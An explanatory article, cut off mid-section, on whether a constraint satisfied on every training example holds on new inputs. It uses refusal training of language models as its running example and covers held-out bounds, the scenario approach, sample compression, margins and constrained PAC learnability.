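# Does satisfying a constraint on every training example carry over to new inputs?

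## What it means for a model to satisfy a constraint on every input

Constrained learning is machine learning in which a model must meet stated requirements while doing another task as well as it can. A standard example is a language model that must refuse every harmful request. Its developers collect harmful prompts and train the model until it refuses all of them. They then want to know whether it will refuse a harmful prompt that nobody collected. Current models still fail some of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

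In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) write the refusal example as an optimization problem. Training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions, subject to two limits. The probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. The second limit is needed because models trained to refuse often start refusing harmless requests too.

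The limits concern probabilities because a language model samples its answers, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured this by running fixed prompts many times. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. Estimates were near zero after a few runs and rose with more runs. So even for a single prompt, the claim that a model refuses is about how often it refuses, and checking it requires a threshold.

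### Average, pointwise and training-set constraints

Let the loss on a harmful prompt be the probability that the model fails to refuse it, and set the limit at 0.10. Suppose ten prompts have these losses:

0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.70

The model's mean rate of failing to refuse across the ten prompts is 0.09. An **average constraint** applies the limit to this mean, and the model meets it because low rates on the first nine prompts offset a high rate on the last. A **pointwise constraint** applies the limit to each input separately, and the model breaks it on the last prompt, where it fails to refuse seven times in ten.

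An average can also hide how common violations are. Nine prompts at 0.11 and one at 0.01 have a mean of exactly 0.10, so the average constraint holds even though nine prompts in ten break the limit. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Everywhere Learning* that a constraint on the mean controls neither the frequency of violations nor their size at individual inputs. The problem is worse with several requirements, because different groups of inputs can break different ones. Every average can then be within its limit even though no group meets all the requirements.

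**Training-set satisfaction** means that the pointwise constraint holds on every training example. Developers want the constraint to hold across the whole distribution of inputs, which Boero and colleagues state as a limit that must hold with probability one. A model that meets this limit will, with probability one, also meet it on any finite sample, but a model that meets it on a sample can still violate it on other inputs. Those violations can let the model reach a lower average training loss than any model that satisfies the constraint across the distribution. A surprisingly good training result may therefore be a sign that the model violates the constraint outside the training set.

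### Three meanings of a guarantee

People who ask for a guarantee on new inputs may have any of three things in mind.

The **violation probability** is the chance that a new input from the training distribution breaks the limit. A low violation probability means P(loss > c) ≤ ε, where c is the limit and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Learning theory usually guarantees only this, even when the training problem imposes a stricter requirement. For example, Boero and colleagues train for a constraint that holds with probability one, but they define learning as successful if the learned model satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε.

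Another is a bound on the size of violations. The usual measure is **conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, the average loss over a chosen percentage of inputs with the highest losses. For the ten prompts above, the two highest losses are 0.05 and 0.70, so CVaR at 20% is 0.375, about four times the overall mean. Hounie and colleagues use the worst 5%. CVaR is still an average, though over fewer inputs. If the last loss were 0.12 instead of 0.70, CVaR at 20% would be 0.085, which is under the limit, but one prompt in ten would still violate it.

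The third is a **per-input guarantee**, an assurance that the constraint holds for each input in a stated set, such as every image within a certain distance of a given photograph. It does not involve a random draw. Robust optimization, the field that plans for the worst case in a set of possibilities, uses requirements of this kind, and the user has to specify the set. Samples generally cannot provide this guarantee without some assumption about the distribution.

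A low violation probability implies neither of the other two. Hounie and colleagues point out that a constraint required only with high probability treats all violations alike, so they can be arbitrarily large as long as they are rare enough. In the ten-prompt example, exactly one prompt breaks the limit whether the last loss is 0.12 or 0.70. A violation probability of 0.1% might also mean that the model always breaks the constraint on one unusual phrasing that makes up a thousandth of requests.

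A failure rate that seems negligible for one query can make at least one failure likely over many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish the share of queries that produce a bad behavior with more than a chosen probability from the risk of the single worst query. They also compute the chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment. If each of 1,000 queries independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, that chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

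### How training treats the limit

Standard training is **empirical risk minimization (ERM)**, which picks the model with the lowest average loss over the N training examples, (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ). That model can still have a very high loss on one example if its losses on the rest are low.

Constrained training adds a term for each example's limit:

(1/N) Σ [ objective(xᵢ) + λᵢ (loss(xᵢ) − c) ]

The number λᵢ is the **multiplier** for example i, the weight that training gives to that example's constraint. It starts small and grows as long as the example violates the limit, which increases the example's influence on training. It shrinks toward zero once the example satisfies the limit with room to spare. An average constraint has one multiplier for all examples, and a fixed penalty has one weight that the developer chooses before training. Hounie and colleagues note that both give easy and hard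 inputs the same weight. Separate multipliers can put more weight on the prompts that are hard for the model to refuse.

This explains how a model can come to meet the limit on all its training examples. It does not yet give a reason to expect the same elsewhere, and the classical argument for expecting it starts from averages. For any one model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the law of large numbers brings the training average close to the true average as the sample grows. Training, however, chooses the model by its score on that same sample, and may land on one whose training score is much better than its true performance. **Uniform convergence** rules this out by requiring the two averages to be close for all models in a class at once:

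|true average loss of f − training average loss of f| ≤ ζ(N), for every model f in the class

Here ζ(N) is an error margin that shrinks to zero as N grows, and the inequality must hold with high probability over the choice of sample. When it does, ERM works because a model with a nearly optimal training average also has a nearly optimal true average. This condition is too weak for some pointwise constraints and too hard to establish usefully for large neural networks.

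### Why held-out examples are stronger evidence

Suppose the developers freeze the model, test it on N fresh harmful prompts drawn independently from the distribution of interest, and find no violations. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound is about 0.05 when p = 3/N and smaller when p is larger, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below about 3/N. For N = 1,000, that is 0.3%.

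Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. The statistician Hanley published it in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a run of operations without complications. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the general version for machine learning: after zero errors in N tests, the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/N with confidence 1 − δ. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, because with zero observed errors that interval has zero width and wrongly treats the error rate as known to be exactly zero.

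The rule applies only if developers finalize the model without knowledge of the test examples. Training examples violate this condition because training selects the model for its success on them. Consider a program that stores 1,000 harmful prompts, refuses exactly those, and complies with everything else. It has no violations on its training set, but it fails almost every time on new harmful prompts. A model that has learned to recognize harmful requests could have the same training record, so the record by itself does not show how a model will behave on new inputs. Held-out tests have the same problem when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes them.

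Training evidence can still count for something if one pays for the choice of model. Langford's version of the price requires a weight P(f) for every candidate model, fixed before anyone sees the data, with the weights summing to at most one. After zero training errors, the bound on the error rate becomes

[ ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ) ] / N

With a million equally weighted candidates and 1,000 examples, the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from 0.3% to about 1.7%, which is still useful. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, if candidates are weighted by the number of bits needed to list their parameters, the formula gives a value in the millions. That bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

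How useful such bounds are in practice depends on the model. Forsyth, in *A Little Learning Theory*, calls held-out error a very good predictor of test error and considers bounds from training error far too loose to matter in practice. Langford is more hopeful, based on results from a collection of small classification problems. On those problems, a training-set bound that tracked the learning algorithm's choices was never vacuous, and it sometimes beat the bound from holding out a fifth of the data. Those problems are very different from the ones language models handle, so Forsyth's view is the safer default for the refusal example.

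Constraints on something other than errors also carry over to new inputs only in a weaker form. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies requirements on how a model reaches its output, for instance that it ignore the background of an image. The paper proves that if a model meets the requirement on all k sampled inputs, its *expected* violation is at most 2R + √(ln(4/δ)/2k), with probability 1 − δ, where R measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise. For k = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.7%. Satisfying the constraint exactly on every sampled input therefore bounds only the average violation on new ones. The paper adds that for arbitrary constraints, nothing can be inferred from a finite sample.

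### What a clean test leaves open

Held-out evidence is better, but the 3/N bound falls slowly as the number of tests, N, grows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial requests, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a harmful response. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day.

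The N in the formula must also count independent trials. A thousand runs of one prompt provide plenty of evidence about that prompt but very little about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks, each with thirty attempts. Neither count can be used directly in a formula for independent draws. A published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule also doesn't establish that there were zero failures.

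Every bound above assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training or test sample. Under **distribution shift**, deployment inputs follow a different one: P_deployment(x) ≠ P_training(x). Someone who searches for a phrasing that gets past the model is not sampling from the original distribution, so a violation probability of 0.3% on ordinary harmful prompts does not limit that person's success rate. Kaur lists a match between test and deployment inputs as a separate condition for any safety claim, alongside evidence that the model has learned more than how to pass the particular test and a large enough sample, which is the only one of these conditions that collecting more prompts of the same kind helps to meet.

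Anyone who claims that satisfying a constraint on the training set carries over to new inputs therefore has to say how often the model will violate the constraint on those inputs, and how badly. They also have to state what those answers assume about the data, the class of models or the inputs the model will meet.

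## Convex problems solved against sampled constraints

Satisfying a constraint on every training example carries over to new inputs most clearly in convex optimization. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An optimization problem is convex if every constraint permits a convex set of solutions and the objective is linear or bowl-shaped. Any local optimum is then also a global one. Engineers write many design problems this way, from controllers to investment portfolios, and the constraints often depend on something uncertain, such as tomorrow's electricity demand.

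Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, describe two established ways to handle the uncertainty. Robust optimization usually has to enforce infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of the uncertain quantity. Chance-constrained optimization tolerates a small violation probability, but that probability is hard to compute, and the set of acceptable solutions may no longer be convex. Their alternative, the **scenario approach**, draws N values δ₁, …, δ_N at random and solves an ordinary convex problem:

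minimize cost(x) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

The d decision variables in x are the numbers to be chosen, and they correspond to a model's parameters. Each δᵢ corresponds to a training example, and f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 is a pointwise constraint.

One of the simplest examples is finding the shortest interval that contains N sampled numbers. The decision variables are the interval's midpoint m and half-width r, and the problem is to minimize r subject to |yᵢ − m| ≤ r for every sampled number yᵢ. The solution is the interval from the smallest sampled number to the largest. A new number violates the constraint if it falls outside this interval.

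### Support constraints and the leave-one-out argument

A **support constraint** is one whose removal changes the solution. In the interval problem, these are the constraints for the smallest and largest numbers, since removing any other number leaves the interval unchanged. A support constraint is always active, meaning the solution lies exactly on its limit. But an active constraint may not be a support constraint, as *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out. If two sampled numbers tie for largest, both constraints are active, but removing only one doesn't change the interval.

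Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace this limit to two theorems of convex geometry, Helly's and Radon's. Radon's theorem leads to a short proof for a linear objective:

1. Suppose there were d + 1 support constraints. Dropping each in turn gives d + 1 better solutions, each of which satisfies every constraint except the dropped one.
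2. Move each of these solutions in a straight line toward the original optimum until they all have the same cost, still lower than the original. They now lie in a flat space of d − 1 dimensions.
3. By Radon's theorem, any d + 1 points in such a space split into two groups such that some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second.
4. Points in the first group satisfy all the constraints dropped for the second, and the other way round. By convexity, the shared point satisfies every constraint. It would then be a permitted solution that costs less than the optimum, which is impossible.

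The guarantee for new constraints follows from a thought experiment with N + 1 draws. Hold out one of them, solve the problem with the other N, and check whether the solution satisfies the held-out constraint. If it does, adding that constraint back changes nothing, so it is not a support constraint of the full problem. The check can therefore fail only for the support constraints of the full problem, of which there are at most d. The draws are independent and come from one distribution, so each of the N + 1 constraints is equally likely to be the held-out one, and the check fails with probability at most d/(N + 1). The held-out constraint is also a fresh draw from the point of view of the solution, which gives

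E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1)

where V is the violation probability of the solution. For the interval, the expected violation is 2/(N + 1), or about 0.2% with 1,000 points.

The argument holds for any distribution, so the engineer doesn't need to know its shape. The number of uncertain quantities doesn't matter either, because the bound for random draws contains only d and N. Covering their possible values with a regular grid would instead take a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

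Even when the expected violation probability is small, an unlucky sample can produce a solution with a large one. Calafiore and Campi bounded the chance of this by applying Markov's inequality to the result above, which gives P(V > ε) ≤ d/(ε(N + 1)). For a linear problem with two decision variables, they needed 19,999 sampled constraints to guarantee a violation probability below 1% with 99% confidence. The solution had an objective value of −1.5594, compared with −1.5590 for the exact robust solution, although the two values can be far apart in other problems.

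### The exact distribution of the violation probability

The true requirement for that linear problem is only about 660 constraints. It follows from a theorem that Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in 2008:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail, the chance that fewer than d of N independent events occur when each has probability ε. Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints with probability one. For these problems the inequality is an equality, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems with d variables.

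The interval problem is fully supported if the numbers come from a continuous distribution, which makes ties impossible. With N = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the formula gives

0.99^1000 + 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99^999 ≈ 0.00004 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0005

So only about one sample in 2,000 would produce an interval that misses more than 1% of new numbers.

With a single decision variable, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for a frozen model that passes N fresh tests. Using the same data to choose and assess the solution therefore does not loosen the upper bound in a one-variable convex problem. Adding a second variable loosens it modestly, from 0.30% to about 0.47% for N = 1,000 at 95% confidence.

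Campi and Garatti also consider 1,650 points in a plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip's three variables are its slope, height and half-width. It covers at least 99% of the distribution with probability about 1 − 10⁻⁵, whatever the distribution. For the smallest disk around the same points, which also has three variables, that probability is only a lower limit, because two points far apart sometimes determine the disk on their own and fewer support constraints can only raise it.

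The proof for fully supported problems is surprisingly short. Let F be the distribution of the violation probability α for a solution based on only d constraints. Now draw m constraints, where m is at least d. A particular group of d constraints supports the overall solution exactly when the solution based on that group satisfies the other m − d, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). There are C(m, d) possible groups, all equally likely, and exactly one of them supports the solution. Their probabilities therefore add up to one:

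C(m, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1, for every m ≥ d

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = α^d. Setting m = N and integrating over α > ε gives the binomial tail.

In practice, engineers choose ε and an acceptable chance β of an unlucky sample, then solve for N. With ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti arrive at 2,942 constraints. Geng and Xie use a simpler but looser rule, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), which gives about 4,300. Lowering β adds few constraints because β enters through a logarithm, whereas cutting ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many.

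The theorem requires convexity, which limits the number of support constraints. The constraints must also be drawn independently from one distribution, so that a new constraint is interchangeable with the sampled ones. The guarantee therefore does not hold under distribution shift. Finally, the sampled problem must have a permitted region with a nonempty interior and a unique solution. Campi and Garatti show that a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the solution with the smallest norm, is enough for uniqueness.

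The theorem covers only the optimal solution. Another point that satisfies all N sampled constraints may have a much higher violation probability. Neural network training usually stops at a point that performs well enough but isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### Finite classes, VC dimension and sample compression

Classical learning theory gets a related guarantee by counting models. Suppose a class H contains finitely many models, and training finds one that makes no errors on N examples. Learning theorists call such a model a consistent hypothesis, and the setting realizable. For the present purpose, an error is a violation of the pointwise constraint. Any one model with a violation probability above ε gets through all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The chance that at least one such model in the class does so is at most |H| times as large. With confidence 1 − δ, every consistent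 model therefore satisfies

violation probability ≤ [ ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ] / N

This is Langford's weighted bound with equal weights. It needs neither convexity nor an optimal solution, because it covers every consistent model at once.

For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, however, ln|H| is 16 billion × ln 2, or about 11 billion. A bound of 1% would require roughly 1.1 trillion examples, far more than any fine-tuning set contains. The scenario theorem would not help even if network training were convex, because d/(N + 1) stays above one until N approaches a billion. These large bounds are not evidence that a network will fail on new inputs, and the bounds designed for networks that fit all their data are based on quantities other than the number of parameters.

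Infinite classes, such as all intervals on a line, need a different measure of size, usually the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points but cannot pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) states that the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε, at a fixed confidence, is of the order of the VC dimension divided by ε. The scenario bound has the same form, with the number of decision variables in place of the VC dimension.

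The two measures can still differ greatly. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) constructs a convex problem with two decision variables and an infinite VC dimension. The VC bound does not apply to this problem, but the expected violation is still at most 2/(N + 1). The leave-one-out argument only has to deal with the solution the procedure returns, while the VC argument has to cover every solution it could return. A proof can therefore succeed without uniform convergence if it uses a specific property of how the procedure chooses its solution.

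**Sample compression**, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986, generalizes the idea that a few constraints determine the solution. Cai and colleagues illustrate it with the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive examples in a plane. At most four of those examples, one for each side, are enough to reconstruct the rectangle.

The reason this helps with new inputs is close to the logic of a held-out test. Fix in advance which k positions in the sample hold the retained examples. The model then depends only on those k, and the other N − k examples serve as fresh tests. A model with a violation probability above ε passes them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). Adding this up over every possible choice of positions gives

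P(V > ε) ≤ C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N−k)

With k = d, this is also the scenario bound that Campi and Garatti improved on. For the interval with 1,000 points and ε = 1%, the bound is 22, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The exact value is 0.0005. The bound is so large because it adds up a failure probability for each of about 500,000 pairs of points, although in any sample only the smallest and largest points determine the interval. The exact proof avoids this overcounting.

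That proof does not extend directly to problems outside convex optimization. There, the binomial tail typically requires nondegeneracy, which roughly means that only one smallest group of constraints determines the solution. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, notes that this assumption excludes distributions with concentrated masses, where exact repeats occur, and that nobody can check it when the distribution is unknown. Berger's bound drops the assumption with little loss. It needs only that the procedure ignores the order of the constraints, satisfies all of them, and does not change its decision when a new constraint is added that the decision already satisfies.

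For the interval around 1,000 points, the upper bounds on the violation probability at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Argument | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Fresh test of an interval fixed in advance | 0.30% |
| Exact theorem (Campi and Garatti) | 0.47% |
| Compression without nondegeneracy (Berger) | 0.77% |
| Original compression bound | 1.6% |
| Expected violation with Markov's inequality (Calafiore and Campi) | 4.0% |

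Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class with a finite VC dimension D allows compression to a number of examples that depends only on D. Moran and Yehudayoff showed in 2016 that it does, but the number of examples their method needs grows exponentially with D. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that about D² log² D examples are enough, with a few extra bits of information. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof. Floyd and Warmuth's 1995 conjecture that the number need only grow in proportion to D is still open.

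For yes-or-no classification, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for learning. Berger and Jungers asked whether the same is true of procedures that choose a decision from sampled constraints. They call a procedure learnable if enough samples bring the violation probability below any chosen level, with any chosen confidence, for every distribution. Either a finite VC dimension or a compression scheme is sufficient for learnability, but neither is necessary.

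In one of their counterexamples, each constraint forbids a single whole number, and the procedure returns one plus the sum of all the forbidden numbers it has seen. No fixed number of retained constraints is enough to reproduce this sum, so there is no compression scheme. The procedure still learns, because its answer is larger than every forbidden number in the sample and can violate only the constraint that forbids the answer itself. The violation probability can therefore exceed ε only if a constraint with probability above ε never appeared in the sample, which becomes very unlikely as N grows.

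Berger and Jungers also define a variant of the VC dimension for such procedures and prove that learning is possible only if this dimension is finite, though finiteness is not sufficient. Their paper gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions, but no condition that is both.

### Bounds that use the solved problem

The number of decision variables is often a pessimistic guide, because many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables. "Wait-and-judge" bounds take advantage of this by solving the problem first and then counting how many constraints mattered. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, have built the method into a software toolbox. The count k, known as the complexity, is the size of the smallest list of sampled constraints that gives the same solution on its own. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t solves

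(β/N) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summed over i = k, …, N − 1

For a convex problem with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled constraints, the exact theorem limits the violation probability to about 12% at 95% confidence before the problem is solved. If the solution turns out to have a complexity of 5, the wait-and-judge bound is about 1.4%. The wait-and-judge bound can also be slightly looser than the exact theorem's. For the interval, whose complexity is always 2, it is 0.88% instead of 0.47%. Wooding and colleagues also give a lower bound on the violation probability, though only under nondegeneracy.

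Early versions of these bounds assumed convexity or nondegeneracy. Garatti and Campi removed both assumptions in 2025, and *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Peng, Chen and Johansson, 2025) sets out what the newer theory requires instead. The order of the constraints must not affect the decision. Adding constraints that the decision already satisfies must leave it unchanged, and adding one that it violates must change it. Ordinary network training does not meet these requirements, because the result depends on the order of the examples, and an example that the network already handles well still enters the average loss and shifts the parameters. Peng and colleagues found that the theory also fails for some games in which the players' strategy sets are not convex, and they had to use an older, looser bound.

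Even where the theory applies, nothing limits the complexity of a nonconvex problem in advance. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the complexity can be as large as N, in which case the bound on the violation probability is 1. The program that stores 1,000 harmful prompts and refuses only those is an example. If its developers leave out any one prompt, the program no longer refuses it, so all 1,000 are needed to reproduce the program. A bound of 1 is appropriate here because the program fails on almost every new harmful prompt.

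Measuring the complexity is also difficult. In convex problems, the active constraints are often enough to identify it. In nonconvex problems, a constraint that the solution satisfies with room to spare can still matter, because without it the solver might have found a better solution elsewhere. Checking this may require removing each constraint in turn and re-solving the problem. For a large network, that would mean a new training run for each example.

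Some nonconvex problems have enough structure to avoid these difficulties. Gallo and colleagues study q constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(δ), where the uncertain quantity δ affects only the limits. However complicated g is, only the tightest sampled value of each limit matters, so at most q samples determine which solutions the constraints permit. The resulting guarantee covers every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints, even if the solver missed the optimum. Gallo and colleagues applied it to deciding which power plants to switch on, using real data on Spanish electricity demand, and found it only slightly more conservative than the general theory.

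### Requiring a margin

Another way to improve the result on new constraints is to demand more than necessary on the sampled ones. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) replaces f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 with f(x, δᵢ) ≤ −γ, for some margin γ > 0. For the refusal model, this could mean training until the failure rate is below 5% on every prompt when the actual limit is 10%.

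Lauer illustrates the effect with a point that must lie inside a circle. Each constraint requires the point to be on the inner side of one straight line that touches the circle. Five sampled lines form a polygon around the circle, with corners that extend beyond it. A solution in one of these corners satisfies all five constraints but has a violation probability of 20%. The margin moves each line inward until the whole polygon fits inside the circle. Every solution that satisfies the five stricter constraints then satisfies all the original ones, so its violation probability is zero. This works because the lines between two sampled ones cut off only a little more than those two do.

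The general theorem promises less than the example delivers. With confidence 1 − δ, where δ is now a small probability, every x satisfies

V(x) ≤ S + 2R/γ + √(ln(1/δ)/2N)

S is the average degree to which x falls short of the margin on the sampled constraints, and R measures how easily the constraint functions can fit random noise. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of variables, and it holds for both convex and nonconvex problems. However, the last term alone is about 3.9% for 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, so the bound stays above zero even when the true violation probability is zero.

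A larger margin makes the term 2R/γ smaller but rules out more solutions, and if it is too large, no solution remains. Lauer therefore also considers a soft margin, which lets some sampled constraints fall short of the margin, with a penalty. This increases S but can allow a larger margin for the others.

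## A one-parameter problem where uniform convergence is not enough

The scenario theorem limits how often a solution breaks new constraints. It does not limit how far that solution lies from the best one that satisfies all of them, as *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach via sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes for robust optimization. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues use a problem with a single parameter to show how large this distance can be:

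minimize (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x

The inputs x are random numbers between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0. "Almost every" means that the constraint may fail only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The objective improves as θ approaches 1, but any θ above 0 violates the constraint because inputs smaller than θ occur with positive probability. The best permitted value is therefore θ = 0, where the objective equals 1.

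A developer with N sampled inputs can enforce θ ≤ xᵢ only on those inputs. Training then sets θ to the smallest sampled x, which satisfies the constraint on every training example and brings the objective below 1. A new input violates the constraint if it is smaller than every sampled input.

### Two distributions with the same violation probability

Let F(t) be the probability that an input is at most t. For any continuous distribution, the learned θ violates the constraint with probability F(θ), and the scenario bound for one decision variable limits this to about 3/N with 95% confidence.

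The bound on θ itself depends on the shape of F near zero. If x is uniform, F(t) = t and θ is at most about 0.003 for N = 1,000. If instead F(t) = exp(1 − 1/t), small inputs are rare. About one in 8,000 is below 0.1, and about one in 180 million is below 0.05. The 95% limits for the two distributions are as follows.

| Distribution | N | Violation probability at most | Learned θ at most | Objective at least (true optimum: 1) |
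|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.994 |
| Uniform | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.000003 | 0.99999 |
| exp(1 − 1/x) | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.147 | 0.73 |
| exp(1 − 1/x) | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.073 | 0.86 |

For the second distribution, a thousand times as much data cuts the violation probability by a factor of a thousand but only halves the limit on θ. Lowering that limit to 0.01 takes about 300 uniform inputs, or about 3 × 10⁴³ inputs from the second distribution. Boero and colleagues note that the error shrinks like 1/N for uniform inputs and like 1/log N for the second distribution, and that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly for others. So no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

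Uniform convergence holds in every one of these cases. The objective does not depend on x, so its training average is exact. For the constraint loss θ − x, the gap between the training average and the true average is the error in the sample mean of x, which is the same for every θ and shrinks like 1/√N. The share of inputs that satisfy θ ≤ x also converges for all θ at once. For N = 1,000, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts its error below about 0.043 at 95% confidence, for any distribution of x. But the answer depends on inputs near zero, which are so rare that these averages contain almost no information about them.

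The size of the violations is also uncontrolled. The worst one is about as large as θ, so it can reach 0.147 under the second distribution. The mean violation, with satisfied constraints counted as zero, is at most θF(θ), or about 0.0004, so a developer who looked only at the mean would see almost nothing wrong.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension to a Class of Non-convex Programs* (2013), a control theory paper, bounds the gap between the sampled and the true optimum by L·h(ε), where ε is the violation probability, L is a constant of the problem, and h describes the tail of the distribution. In the one-parameter problem, h(ε) is the value below which a share ε of the inputs falls. For ε = 0.3%, that is 0.003 under the uniform distribution and 0.147 under the other distribution. An engineer who knows h can bound the gap, but samples alone do not provide h.

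### Approximate feasibility and near-optimality

Learning theorists call a class of models probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if enough samples bring the trained model's loss close to the best in the class, with high probability and for every distribution. Boero and colleagues extend this to constraints. A class is **probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable** if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size that works for all distributions, so that training returns with probability at least 1 − δ a model f with

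|average objective of f − P\*| ≤ ε and P(loss of f ≤ c) ≥ 1 − ε

P\* is the lowest average objective among models in the class that satisfy the constraint almost everywhere. The left condition is near-optimality and the right one is approximate feasibility.

Feasibility carries over from the training set if an indicator of constraint satisfaction converges uniformly. The indicator equals 1 if a model satisfies the constraint on an input and 0 if it does not, so a model that satisfies every training constraint has a training average of exactly 1. If the indicator converges uniformly with error ζ_I, the model's true average is at least 1 − ζ_I, and its violation probability is at most ζ_I. Uniform convergence of the loss would not be enough. Dividing every loss and the limit by 1,000 brings the training and true averages of the loss 1,000 times closer together, but the same inputs still violate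 the constraint.

The upper bound needed for near-optimality is also easy to prove. The best valid model satisfies every sampled constraint, so training could have chosen it, and the model training did choose must have a training objective at least as low. If the objective converges uniformly with error ζ₀, the chosen model's true objective is at most P\* + 2ζ₀. This argument doesn't give a lower bound. In the one-parameter problem, training reaches an objective of 0.73, although no valid solution can get below 1.

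Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, required only the upper bound on the objective. By that definition, the one-parameter problem is easy, because an objective of 0.73 satisfies "at most 1 + ε". They concluded that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning and that the number of samples needed is proportional to [d + ln(1/δ)]/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For pointwise constraints, this is compatible with the later negative result because the two papers define success differently.

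The weaker definition is enough for a developer who cares only about how often the model fails. The stronger one matters to someone who wants to know how much full compliance would worsen the objective, since the training objective can badly understate this. Neither definition limits the size of violations.

With average constraints, training can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a model that satisfies the true constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) constructs a choice between two models with true objectives of 1/16 and 1/8. The better model lies exactly on both of its limits. Sampling error loosens one limit and tightens the other, so one of the two sampled constraints always rules out the better model. Training therefore picks the worse model with probability one, however large the sample. This outcome fails to meet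 even the 2020 definition, although Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem was meant to cover average constraints too. Pointwise constraints avoid this failure because sampling never rules out a valid model.

### Multipliers as sensitivity divided by probability

Boero and colleagues explain the slow convergence through the multipliers. Relaxing the constraint near x = 0 by a small amount u lets θ rise to u, which lowers the objective from 1 to (1 − u)², or by about 2u. Relaxing it anywhere else changes nothing. All of the problem's sensitivity, a total of 2, therefore sits at a single point that a random sample has no chance of containing. The optimal multiplier for an input is

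λ\*(x) = sensitivity of the optimum to the constraint at x ÷ probability of sampling x

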